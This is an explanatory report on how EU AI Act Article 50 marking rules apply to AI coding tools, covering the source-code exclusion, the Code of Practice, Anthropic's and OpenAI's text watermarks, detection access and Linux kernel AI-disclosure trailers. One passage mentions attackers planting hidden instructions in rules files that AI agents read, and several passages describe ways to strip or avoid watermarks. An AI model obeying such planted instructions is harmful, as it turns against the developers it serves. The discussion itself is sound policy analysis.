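Under the Act, an employer that only uses the tool is a deployer, not a provider. The developer who pasted in the merge function is not a provider either. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and some published text about matters of public interest, but a function for merging records is neither. The employer could become a provider if it trained an existing system further on its own code and put the result into service under its own name.

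### Where the guidelines put source code

The guidelines define text as a sequence of characters or numbers that people can read and interpret for meaning. Source code fits that definition, and EU drafters at first treated it as text. In the first draft of the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with Article 50, they called software code "a specific type of AI-generated text" and asked for feasible ways to mark it (European Commission, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza*, December 2025). The draft guidelines of May 2026 exempted code instead, as Conventus Law noted, and the final version does too.

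The final exclusion covers anything written in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language for a computer to interpret, compile or execute. The guidelines list SQL database queries, YAML and JSON configuration files, infrastructure-as-code (files that describe servers and networks), schemas, scripts and software libraries. The exclusion "may also include" natural-language comments and contextual information if they "form an integral part of the source code". The guidelines do not mention docstrings, READMEs or commit messages.

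The European Commission bases the exclusion on the purpose of Article 50(2), which is to protect people from deception and manipulation by helping them distinguish AI-generated content from other content. Content is excluded if it has nothing to do with that purpose and people either can't perceive it or aren't meant to interpret, verify or act on it. A settings file that only a server reads fits this description, but the merge function fits it less well because a reviewer has to interpret and verify the code before accepting it. Even so, the exclusion itself depends on what the language is for and has no exception for code that people review, so a provider can leave the function unmarked with some confidence, unless a court eventually interprets the Act differently.

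It is less clear whether comments count as part of the code, because of the words "may" and "integral". "Integral" makes more sense as a description of a comment's place and subject than of whether the program needs it, since Python ignores all comments. A comment explaining the next line would then count as part of the code, while a long essay pasted into a file behind comment symbols might not.

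In *Part 1*, the law firm William Fry concluded from the May draft that the exclusion probably covered comments and docstrings inside code, but not documentation, explanations or user-facing descriptions that the same system wrote separately. The final text supports this reading for comments, with the qualifications above. For docstrings and separate documentation, the reading is still an inference, but a sound one. A docstring sits inside the code, while separate documentation is text for people to read, and nothing in the source-code exclusion exempts it.

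The word "markup" could make the exclusion much broader. Markdown and HTML are markup languages, which software interprets to display a page. Taken literally, the exclusion would cover every README written in Markdown and many chatbot answers, which often use Markdown for headings and lists. That would defeat the purpose of Article 50(2), so a regulator would presumably treat the formatting symbols as code and the sentences between them as text.

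A coding agent also gives the developer an explanation at the end of a task, which is ordinary text. The agent's intermediate reasoning and web requests fall outside Article 50(2), as do messages between agents that never reach a person.

### Edits, translations and in-house tools

Even ordinary text doesn't need a mark if the system only helped with standard editing or did not substantially alter what the user supplied. Correcting the spelling in a README counts as standard editing, but summarizing it or rewriting it in a way that changes its style, structure and meaning does not. The guidelines list AI translation as exempt, so a translated README needs no mark. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorizes for detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

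When one tool does both kinds of work, the exceptions apply to each output separately. To use them, a provider that watermarks text during generation would have to work out which kind of request it was handling, so marking everything may be simpler.

The guidelines also exempt some industrial and business-to-business systems from marking, on strict conditions. The output must be strictly technical, which can include technical instructions and internal documentation. It must be intended only for a limited, predefined group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organizations, and not for sharing outside the company. There must also be safeguards, such as access controls, against foreseeable misuse. A bank that built its own assistant to write maintenance notes for one engineering team might meet all of these conditions. The exemption excludes public and consumer-facing systems,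 such as a coding tool on sale to the public.

### What kind of mark is enough

Article 50(2) does not require providers to use a watermark. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, also give metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logging and fingerprints as examples. The chosen method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Under the guidelines, a robust method must still allow accurate detection after deliberate attacks. On a strict reading, no text watermark could meet that standard, because a determined editor can remove any of them. Text watermarks therefore depend on the feasibility qualification to comply.

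Feasibility also limits what regulators can demand. The European Commission defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. A provider would not have to adopt a pseudorandom code or a meaning-based watermark just because a paper reported better results, but it would have to update its method as good practice changed.

The final Code of Practice, published on June 10, 2026, sets out specific measures for meeting these general requirements. Where no single technique is good enough, it requires at least two layers of marking. An image needs signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that one layer is enough for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026), "containerised" text that can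 circulate online still needs both layers. A manual delivered as a PDF would presumably count, while the same words in a chat window would need only a watermark.

Free-form text under 200 tokens needs no watermark, though the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that this threshold may fall as the technology improves. The drafters acknowledged that detection may be less reliable in shorter passages, and the threshold already seems low given the weak results for SynthID-Text's public version at that length. Earlier drafts allowed a provenance certificate instead of a watermark for text, but PPC Land reports that the final version dropped this option.

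Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to comply, so companies that sign can rely on its measures throughout the EU. According to the European Commission, companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate, and national authorities may assess those methods separately. The guidelines suggest that these companies compare their methods with the Code's measures point by point. According to the guidelines, they can also expect more requests for information.

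On November 18, 2026, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, xAI and DeepSeek were not on the list. Google and Meta signed but warned about added regulatory complexity.

### A function, a docstring, a README and a commit message

Suppose a signatory's coding tool writes the merge function, its docstring, a README for the project and a commit message.

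| Output | Position under the guidelines | Watermark needed under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Excluded as source code | No |
| Docstring | Not named, probably excluded as part of the code | Probably not |
| README | Not named, ordinary text | Yes, unless it is under 200 tokens |
| Commit message | Not named, probably ordinary text | Only if it is unusually long |

The function clearly doesn't have to be marked, although Anthropic chooses to mark Claude's code anyway. A docstring is a description placed inside the function as a string, such as "Return the latest record for each email address." Python normally keeps it in memory while the program runs, so it is more closely tied to the program than a comment is. Other software can collect docstrings into a manual that people read separately from the code. But the tool has to add any watermark when it writes the docstring, before it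 is clear whether the text will end up in a manual, so it makes more sense to treat the docstring as code.

A README introduces a project to its potential users. A 600-word README has about 800 tokens by the Code's rough conversion, well above the threshold. If the project is open source, the provider can't rely on the exemption for internal technical output either.

A commit message is the note that Git stores with a change to explain it. A provider would have a weak case for calling it "contextual information", and so part of the source code, because Git keeps the message outside the source files and its readers are people. The question matters mostly for agents that write several paragraphs about each change, since the threshold is only about 150 words and a message of one or two sentences rarely reaches it.

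An agent may also have to identify itself openly. Article 50(1) requires systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Paul, Weiss give a coding assistant used by professional developers as an obvious case. That exception would cover the developer who started the agent, but not necessarily an open-source volunteer who gets a reply from it while reviewing its work. Under the guidelines, the agent should also disclose whom it is acting for.

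### Who can use the detector

Signatories must offer a free detector, though a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organizations always get free access with no limit on volume. So do trusted flaggers, organizations with official status for reporting illegal content online.

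The contractor accused of using AI belongs to none of these groups. The law firm PLMJ reports that the Code limits less reliable detection methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. This is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which require providers to make detection available to anyone who may be exposed to the content. A restriction would hinder attackers, but the contractor would need a specialist to check the README they are accused of writing with AI. The provider has no duty to offer a detector for the function itself, because Article 50(2) doesn't cover source code.

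The rules also affect what a watermark may contain and how submitted text is handled. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, quotes a measure requiring any additional information in a watermark to appear in the detection results. The European Commission says providers should not process information about the content's creator for marking or detection. A multi-bit watermark containing a user number would be hard to reconcile with that, but one that named only the model would not. According to PPC Land, signatories must also delete a submitted text as soon as they have checked it.

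For now, someone with a text of unknown origin may have to try each provider's detector in turn. Signatories have until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. Freshfields lists options including a standard interface that sends a query to the right detector, a readable signpost in the content that names the detector to use, and a detector that several providers run together.

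### Dates and fines

Article 50(2) has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave older systems a grace period until December 2, 2026, so an unmarked README from October 2026 may have come from an older tool that did not yet have to mark its output. Nobody has to go back and mark output from before August 2.

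The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million, and a startup with €10 million up to €300,000. Authorities may reduce a fine if the company complies with the Code.

National authorities handle most enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. That would put Claude Code under the AI Office, while a startup's tool built on Claude would normally come under a national authority.

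### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) is narrower. It applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users and requires hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, along with a free detection tool for the same media. It does not require marks in text, including code. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the starting date from January 1 to August 2, 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply.

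China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on September 1, 2025, cover text. Services such as chatbots and writing tools must add a visible notice to generated text, and providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The measures encourage digital watermarks as another form of hidden label but do not require them. A user can ask for a copy without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labeling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

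The Chinese measures do not mention or exempt source code, so it could count as generated text. But a plain source file has no metadata field for the hidden label, and a visible notice would have to go in a comment to keep the program working.

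## Deciding whether a coding tool should mark its output

EU law does not require a mark on source code, so each maker of a coding tool must decide whether to add one. Anthropic decided to mark everything its supported models write, including code. Its announcement in August 2026 started a dispute over whether it should.

### How Anthropic introduced the mark

Anthropic first described the plan on a help page, which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reproduced on August 11. In that version, the company promised that every Claude model launched in the EU from August 2 would mark its text. The mark would apply worldwide, in Claude Code as well as in the chat app and the API, which connects other companies' software to Claude. Some reports suggested that marking had begun, but Search Engine Journal noted that the page listed no model that already marked its text. On August 14, Anthropic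 explained the method and wrote that "future" Claude models would use it.

By December 3, Anthropic had listed 19 models with text watermarks, going back to Claude Opus 3. It also watermarks the output of supported models that customers use through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A startup that builds a coding tool on Claude through one of these services passes the watermark on to its own customers, who may not know which model the tool uses.

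According to *Watermarks Without Verification*, users can't turn the mark off, and Anthropic offered no switch for it when it published its list of models and products in December. API customers could still get code with little or no mark by changing the temperature or related settings on one of six older models, though this gap is accidental. Desyatirikov reports that customers can't change these settings on the newer Claude generation he tested, so the gap will close as the older models retire.

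In August, Anthropic promised a detection service "soon". By December it was in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, independent researchers and educational organizations. Some enterprises can also use it to check their own Claude output if the AI Act obliges them to. A free tool lets anyone check a file's signed metadata, but it does not test text for the watermark.

Anthropic says it marks text outside Europe because it doesn't "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". Raschka found this puzzling, because the software adds the mark during generation and could leave it out for users elsewhere without retraining the model. Someone replied that the Act can also cover output that people use in the EU. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University analysis, calls worldwide marking a choice and suggests that one version is simpler and cheaper to run than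 two.

Both explanations are plausible. A developer in Brazil may write a README for a German client, and the location of the request would not reveal that. But the European Commission says incidental use in the EU should not be enough to bring a foreign system under the Act, and OpenAI has since limited its own default mark by region. EU law also exempts code wherever the developer is, so geography doesn't explain why Anthropic marks it.

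### What OpenAI, Google and others do

In August, OpenAI was marking images and audio but described marking text only as a goal. Vaughan (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had until December 2 to comply because it was on the market before August 2. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on October 5, set out a narrower plan than Anthropic's. OpenAI would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, and API customers anywhere could turn on the mark for certain models. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, quotes the company: "We are not making text watermarking a global default at launch."

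OpenAI calls its watermarking method textGrain. Dao and colleagues write that it uses a key to assign scores to tokens, then biases the random choice of tokens according to those scores, with a limit on the bias based on entropy. In November they reported that OpenAI was rolling it out to Codex in the EU.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, gives OpenAI's test results at a 1% false-positive target. The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less freedom in word choice, so code would probably be difficult too. Rijo adds that OpenAI did not say what makes Codex output eligible for the mark. It is therefore unclear whether the mark covers the code Codex writes or only the explanations around it.

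Google has marked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, two years before the EU rule applied. When Google signed the Code of Practice in July 2026, Massin (2026) warned in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that overlapping labels could confuse the people they were meant to help. The statement does not mention coding tools.

| Company | Text it marks | Coding tool | Who can test text |
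|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All text from supported models, worldwide | Claude Code, including code | Eligible organizations and some enterprises |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; API text anywhere if the customer turns it on | Codex in the EU; code not specified | Approved researchers and expert organizations |
| Google | Text in Gemini's consumer products | Not mentioned in its July statement | A restricted group |

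Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Mistral have also signed the Code. This commits them to marking text, but the law exempts source code, so GitHub Copilot and Mistral's coding tools may or may not mark it. The same is true of any signatory that has not published its policy on code.

### Invisible information in a codebase

The developer Nick Dobos objected to having invisible information in a codebase that he couldn't control. "Information" could mean a message that another program might read, such as the hidden instructions that attackers have put in rules files. If Anthropic's description is accurate, Claude's watermark can't give such instructions, because the file contains only visible words and an AI agent reading a comment gets the same words as the developer. Anyone can check for hidden characters by listing the code points in Claude's output.

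The developer never controlled the choices that carry the mark either. If Claude calls a variable `newest` instead of `latest`, a random draw picked that name, as it would have without a watermark. The developer can still rename the variable.

However, Anthropic could use the key to test a public repository for signs that Claude wrote much of the code, while an owner without access to the detector could not run the same test or dispute the result. Developers also had a recent reason to want more than an assurance, because Anthropic had hidden a marker in Claude Code's own requests for about three months without announcing it.

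The Code of Practice may limit the developer's control further. According to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, an article by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, providers must forbid users in their terms of service from removing the watermark. Gruber objects that, taken literally, such terms would ban rephrasing a model's text. IPTC describes the corresponding rule for metadata as a ban on intentional removal. If the same reading applies to watermarks, a developer who refactors a function to make it clearer would not break the terms, even if the change removes the watermark.

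### How much a commit could reveal

How much someone can learn about a codebase from the mark depends on how much code they test. For Claude's kind of watermark, one can calculate a limit that holds for any number of tournament rounds.

Let D again be the chance that two draws from the model's probabilities would give different tokens, which is ½ for an even choice between two words and 0 for a forced token. One round raises a marked token's expected value by D/4, and the standard deviation is ½. If the detector gives each round the best possible weight, the round adds this much to the square of the token's z-score:

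(D/4 ÷ ½)² = D²/4

For a choice between two words, the same round also lowers D by D²/4 on average. All the rounds together therefore can't contribute more than the starting value of D, which is ½ for an even choice. If a text of N tokens has n even choices and the rest are forced, its average z-score can't exceed:

z = n / √(2N)

Suppose a commit (a set of changes that a developer saves together) consists of functions like the earlier example, each with 60 tokens and 15 even choices. The table assumes that nobody has edited the code and that the detector counts every token.

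| Code tested | Tokens | Average z, one round | Highest average z, any number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 60 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| A commit of three functions | 180 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| A commit of eight functions | 480 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Twenty commits of three functions | 3,600 | 3.8 | 10.6 |

A commit of three functions would usually fall short of the z-score of 3.72 needed for a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, while a month of such commits could easily pass it. An auditor could therefore learn more from a whole repository than from one disputed change. A detector that gave less weight to forced tokens would do better, but it would have to recognize them without the model's probabilities.

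The same calculation applies to identifying a customer. If a provider gave each of a million customers a separate key and accepted a 1% chance of wrongly matching an unmarked text to any of them, it would need a z-score of about 5.6. At best, code like this could reach that score in about 1,000 tokens, so even a small repository might be enough.

Anthropic says that neither Claude's watermark nor its key reveals anything about a user. An outsider can't verify that from Claude's answers, because they don't show whether every customer shares the same key.

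### Accusing a developer

Critics also worry that the mark will lead to false accusations. Goedecke answers that a person is much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark by accident. For ordinary prose, this is a good reason to trust a keyed test more than a classifier that looks for AI habits. The argument is less reassuring for code, because SynthID produced excess false positives on Python. Dao and colleagues recommend against detectors that set their threshold from a sample of unmarked text when a false positive would do serious harm, as it would to a developer facing dismissal.

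Even a correct detection can lead to an unfair accusation. Anthropic warns on its help page that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" and that Claude may not be the original author. The UNU analysis points out that professors, hiring managers and courts won't have read that page before acting on a result. Forged and inherited marks add to the risk.

Gruber complained in August that only Anthropic could check for a watermark. By December others could too, but mainly groups likely to investigate someone else. A university can apply to test a student's program, but neither the student nor an accused contractor can apply as an individual. In a fair process, the accused person could rerun the test, see the score and learn the false-positive rate for code in that programming language.

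A mark is not by itself evidence that someone broke the law. Laws generally do not require people to disclose every use of AI, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A developer who used Claude would normally be at fault only under a contract, a course rule or an employer's policy. Many such rules distinguish between writing code and correcting it.

### Work that Claude only edited

In *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, Stan (2026) objects that Anthropic marks grammar corrections, which EU law exempts. She explains that a model-level watermark can't distinguish a full draft from a corrected comma. Gruber goes further and warns that anyone who uses Claude for proofreading risks having the whole text flagged.

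Gruber's warning is unlikely to come true for light proofreading. When Claude copies a sentence that needs no correction, it gives each word a probability near 1, so the copied words carry almost no mark. Suppose a developer asks Claude to correct a 200-token docstring, and Claude makes ten even choices while copying the rest. By the formula above, the average z-score can't exceed 0.5, far below any sensible threshold. If the developer asks Claude to improve the docstring instead, and it makes 120 even choices, the limit rises to 6 and the detector may well flag the result.

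The mark therefore roughly follows how many free choices Claude made, which is fairer than Stan's objection suggests. But Claude can choose the wording without supplying the ideas, as when it translates a developer's comments. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* describes the same problem for press officers who use Claude to translate or tidy statements that people drafted.

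### Tracing flawed code to a model

Security is one of the main arguments for marking code. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that code from language models contains exploitable vulnerabilities at least about as often as human-written code does. They argue that when such code reaches production, investigators need to know which model release generated it so they can notify the provider and look for the same fault elsewhere.

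Anthropic's description of its mark doesn't say that a positive result shows which of the 19 models was involved. The company could make this possible without identifying users by giving each model its own key. Testing for 19 keys while keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1 in 10,000 would mean raising the threshold from about 3.72 to 4.41, so detection would take about 40% more text. That is a small drawback for a large repository, but it would make the mark even harder to detect in a single function.

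Investigators can often search for the fault itself rather than a mark. If a model tends to build database queries in an unsafe way, a scanner can find those queries whoever wrote them, even in edited or copied code. A mark would be more useful when a provider knows that a release was faulty but can't describe the fault precisely, for instance after learning that someone tampered with the model's training data. Reviewers could then start with the files that test positive, but they couldn't assume that the others were safe.

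### Copyright, training data and coursework

Companies have other reasons to want to know where code came from. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* points to growing concern about copyright as more generated code enters commercial software. *RoCoMark* (2026), which proposes a code watermark designed to survive rewriting by a language model, raises concerns about unauthorized redistribution and academic misconduct.

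A watermark can't show whether a model copied a function from a project with a restrictive license, because the pattern comes from the key and not from the training data. It may matter more when a company claims copyright in the code. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, US Copyright Office guidance says that material generated solely from prompts is not eligible for protection, and that applicants must disclose AI-generated content and describe the human author's contribution. The firm expects that a watermark could become evidence in a dispute over authorship. A competitor sued for copying a company's software might use a positive test to argue that no person had written it, so the mark could hurt the customer who paid for the coding tool. Anthropic says that the mark does not affect ownership, but a court could still consider it.

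Keeping generated code out of training data is an easier use to defend, because an error harms nobody's reputation. If a filter wrongly removes 1% of human-written files, the model's maker loses little. But the filter might not remove much generated code. If 30% of the files in a collection come from Claude and the detector finds a fifth of those, removing every flagged file would lower Claude's share only to about 26%. A company also needs access to other providers' detectors to find code from their models.

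For coursework, the detector's weaknesses matter more. Many programming exercises require only a short function, which provides little evidence. Students are also learning to rename variables and restructure code, and these edits can weaken the watermark. Gruber predicts that dishonest users will run their text through a paraphrasing tool, leaving honest users to face suspicion. A university could get stronger evidence from a long final project with a report as well as code, but it would still have to establish whether Claude had done more than the course allowed.

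### Counting AI-written code

Some employers want to use marks to measure how much of their code comes from AI. In *Why watermarking your code is a bad idea*, a consultant who writes as mattvsts reports that this is the most common request from clients introducing AI tools, and that some want figures for each person. The consultant questions what such a figure would mean. A developer may accept a suggestion that completes half a line, or rewrite most of a generated function, and there is no obvious rule for whether either counts as AI code. If the company labels generated lines with comments, its developers have to maintain the labels and may start to game the numbers. The consultant argues that this damages trust and recommends the DORA metrics instead, which track how quickly and reliably teams deliver software.

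A statistical watermark avoids some of these problems. Developers have no labels to maintain, and the company can estimate a total without judging individual files. If the detector flags a share f of the files, wrongly flags a share a of the unmarked ones and finds a share b of the marked ones, the estimated share of marked files is:

(f − a) / (b − a)

If a company's detector flags 60 of 1,000 files, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 20%, the estimated share of files written with the AI tool is 5/19, or about 26%. If the detection rate is 10% instead, the estimate rises to about 56%. Anthropic has published no detection rate for code, and the rate would vary with the language and with how much each team edits. The company would have to measure the rate on its own projects before it could rely on the estimate, and the estimate still would not show whether the tool had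 helped.

### Leaving code unmarked

Since EU law exempts code, a provider could satisfy critics such as Dobos by turning the mark off for code. Gruber quotes the developer James Padolsey, who argues that Anthropic's "blanket, model-level implementation" appears broader than the law's minimum and discards distinctions that the law tried to preserve. Vaughan, in a guide for Codex users, points out that one of those distinctions is between source code and a README.

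A coding agent may write both code and prose in a single task, and the software has to decide whether to apply the mark before it draws each token. But the agent often names a file before writing its contents, so the software could turn the mark off for `merge.py` and leave it on for `README.md`. In a chat answer, it could look for the symbols that open and close a block of code. The detector would not need a record of these switches, since it would treat the unmarked code like any other unmarked text.

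These rules would sometimes fail. An agent can write a file through a general command instead of a file-editing tool, and other companies' tools may use formats that the provider doesn't recognize. Users could also get an unmarked essay by asking for it inside a Python comment. This would not help determined users much, because they can already remove a mark by paraphrasing, but the provider would have to explain to regulators why its system produced unmarked prose.

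An account setting would be simpler for the provider. OpenAI already lets API customers decide whether to turn its mark on, and Anthropic could let organizations turn its mark off if they use Claude only for code. The organization would then be responsible for any README or other text that needed a mark. This setting would meet Dobos's objection for code that his own organization generates, but not for code from outside contributors. It would also make the mark less useful for tracing flawed code, because the provider could no longer expect to find the mark in most of what its model wrote.

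### Opening the mark to inspection

Other remedies would keep the mark and let outsiders check the claims about it. A provider could keep the key secret but publish a full specification, including the number of rounds, how the mark handles repeated contexts and whether it can carry a message. OpenAI has published a technical report on textGrain and plans to release the technology as open source. The report allowed Dao and colleagues to find keys that produce too many false positives, which is a good argument for publication.

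A specification can't show that the deployed system follows it. Outside tests can help, but Anthropic's extension of the mark to older models has made them harder. Desyatirikov used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as unmarked controls in September, and by December Anthropic listed both as marked. Anyone repeating the experiment would need other models for comparison.

A detector that developers could run on their own computers would let the contractor check an accusation and let companies test confidential code without sending it to a provider. But the detector would have to contain Claude's secret key, which people could use to forge the mark, unless Anthropic switched to a watermark with a separate public key. People could still remove that watermark. For now, an online service that gives accused people a limited number of tests would meet much of the same need, though not for companies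 that can't share their code.

An independent auditor could inspect the system without making the key public. *Watermarks Without Verification* lists what the audit would have to cover: the settings that control the mark's strength, the entropy thresholds below which it switches off, how the provider manages its keys and calibrates the detector, and how the mark behaves across languages and types of content. For a coding tool, the auditor should also measure false positives on human-written code and compare how many programs pass their tests with and without the mark. Of these remedies, only an audit could confirm Anthropic's statement that its keys reveal nothing about users. The public would have to trust the auditor. The auditor would also need to return regularly, because a provider can change its keys or settings and Anthropic has added several new models since August.

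## Recording AI use openly in a repository

A project can also ask its contributors whether they used AI and keep their answers with the code. Many developers end their commit messages with trailers, which are lines with a label, a colon and a value. "Co-authored-by" credits a second author, and "Assisted-by" names a tool that helped. Some coding tools write these lines themselves. According to *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, Claude Code normally adds a trailer naming the model. It also adds a footer to the description of a pull request, the page where a contributor asks a project to accept a change.

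### What one commit establishes

Suppose a developer named Ana Sousa commits the merge function with this message:

```text
commit 8c1f4e2
Author: Ana Sousa <ana@example.org>
Date:   Tue Mar 10 14:02:11 2026 +0000

    Merge duplicate customer records

    Claude Code wrote merge_duplicates() from one prompt:
    "Keep the newest record for each email address."
    I wrote the tests.

    Assisted-by: LLM [codegen]
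    Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6 <noreply@anthropic.com>
    Signed-off-by: Ana Sousa <ana@example.org>
```

| Line | What it establishes | Who could falsify or delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit number | The files and message are the ones Git used to compute this number | Nobody can alter the commit and keep the number, but someone who controls the branch can replace the commit |
| Author and date | The name in someone's Git settings and the time on their clock | Anyone who types Ana's name into their own settings |
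| Description | Ana's account of who did what | Ana |
| Assisted-by | A declaration that a model generated code | Ana, or a maintainer who edits the message |
| Co-Authored-By | Claude Code added its usual credit, or someone typed it | The same people |
| Signed-off-by | A promise that Ana has the right to submit the code | Anyone can type it, but a false promise may have legal consequences |

A cryptographic signature would strengthen this record only a little. If Ana signs the commit with a private key, nobody else can pass off a different message as hers, but she can still sign a false statement. Signed build records have a similar limit. The server that compiles the program signs a statement of which commit it used, so users can check that their download came from Ana's commit, but they still have to trust her about who wrote the code.

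Ana can delete a trailer with one command before she publishes the commit. If she deletes it later, the IDs of that commit and every later one change, which people with copies of the repository will notice. A maintainer who receives patches by email can also remove the trailer while applying them. Corbet (2026) reported in *coding-assistants* that at least one Linux kernel maintainer removed Assisted-by trailers this way.

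A log of the session with the tool gives more detail. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to include their prompts if a few prompts produced most of the code, and to summarize longer sessions. But a prompt is a weaker record than a script, because a reviewer can rerun a script and get the same change, while the same prompt may produce different code the next time. Hellwig (2026), in *coding-assistants*, praised developers who use sed or Coccinelle, two tools for automatic editing, and put the script in the commit message. Logs can also expose confidential material, and contributors can edit them before sharing them.

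### Why Linux dropped its trailer

The Linux kernel introduced an Assisted-by trailer in 2026 and dropped it the same year. The idea came from the 2025 Maintainers Summit, a meeting of senior kernel developers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin promised to write down a policy without committing to enforce it. The resulting policy shipped with Linux 7.0 and called for the tool's name and the model's version. A patch to the contributor guide, *docs*, added a warning that leaving out the trailer "may impede the acceptance of your work".

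Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for recording which model a developer used. If a court ruled against a particular model in a copyright case, developers could find the commits that model might have tainted. They could do the same if a model turned out to tend to produce a certain type of security flaw. He would not predict whether either use would ever matter.

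In July, Christian Brauner proposed shortening the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Theodore Ts'o added that some developers use unreleased products whose names are secret (quoted in Carvalho Chehab 2026, *Documentation*). By September, the short form was in *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation. It solved both problems, but the trailer no longer identified the model, which ruled out the two uses Corbet had described.

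The trailer also left out the detail reviewers wanted most, which was how a contributor had used a model. Hildenbrand (2026) complained of this in *Documentation*, and said that without the trailer he did not know whether a model had been used at all. Konstantin Ryabitsev had already tried a fuller version, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". Another participant in *Documentation* asked how much help should count, since a developer might submit a model's first attempt or review its work carefully.

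Jeff Layton wanted to remove the requirement. Pinchart (2026), in *Documentation*, quoted his reasons, which included uneven compliance and the lack of a clear purpose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, replied in *Documentation* that he used the information to decide how to review a patch, and that anyone who lied would be responsible for the lie. A developer in *coding-assistants* countered that people sending poor submissions would always omit the trailer, and that good submissions that included it would face prejudice.

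In data available by October, about 10% of 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 carried the trailer, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Levin, who now proposed removing the trailer, thought AI use was much more common. Many contributors did not know about the requirement, and others ignored it on purpose.

Nobody knows how many commits involved AI, so the disclosure rate cannot be calculated from the 10%. If the true share were 40%, contributors would have disclosed a quarter of their AI use. A third of the commits without a trailer would also have involved AI, so a missing trailer would lower the chance that a commit involved AI only from 40% to 33%. Levin's change in *checkpatch* let the kernel's automatic patch checker recognize the trailer, but no script can determine from a patch whether the trailer's statement is true.

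Kroah-Hartman came to support removal. Laurent Pinchart argued that clear expectations were worth having even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposed restricting particular tools and wrote that developers should understand their code whatever they used to write it. By November 5, Linux kernel documentation no longer asked for the trailer.

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to an account quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they agreed that this information should go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. That suits reviewers, who had said in *Documentation* that they needed the information when a patch arrived, in any form a person could read. A cover letter is less useful to someone investigating a fault years later, who would have to match commits with old emails.

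LPAR objects to this loss and warns that companies could stop honoring Linux's open-source license, because nobody could separate the human-written parts from AI output that US copyright does not protect. The legal argument is overstated, since the Copyright Office guidance it quotes lets people claim copyright in their own contributions to a mixed work. But without good records, people would find it harder to prove which contributions are theirs.

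### Four projects' rules

| Project | AI-generated contributions | Disclosure | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Accepted if a person takes responsibility | Expected in the cover letter or commit message | Each maintainer can reject the work or ask for more tests or explanation |
| Debian | Accepted on the same terms as other work | Encouraged | The usual standards for all contributions |
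| Gentoo | Forbidden | None, because of the ban | No test or penalty in the adopted wording |
| NetBSD | Forbidden without written approval | Necessary to get approval | The core team decides on approval and mediates disputes over commits |

The Linux kernel's rules do not let an AI agent add "Signed-off-by", because only a person can make the legal promise behind it. The person who signs must review the generated code, check its license and take full responsibility for it. A maintainer can therefore hold the signer to account without first proving that they used AI.

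Debian, which assembles thousands of programs into an operating system, voted in August 2026 on eight proposals about generative AI (*General Resolution*, 2026). The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits its use. Contributors must meet the same standards whatever tools they use, and they must understand, review and test the work they submit. The proposal leaves open whether AI output is subject to copyright and asks contributors to avoid material whose legal status they can't reasonably justify.

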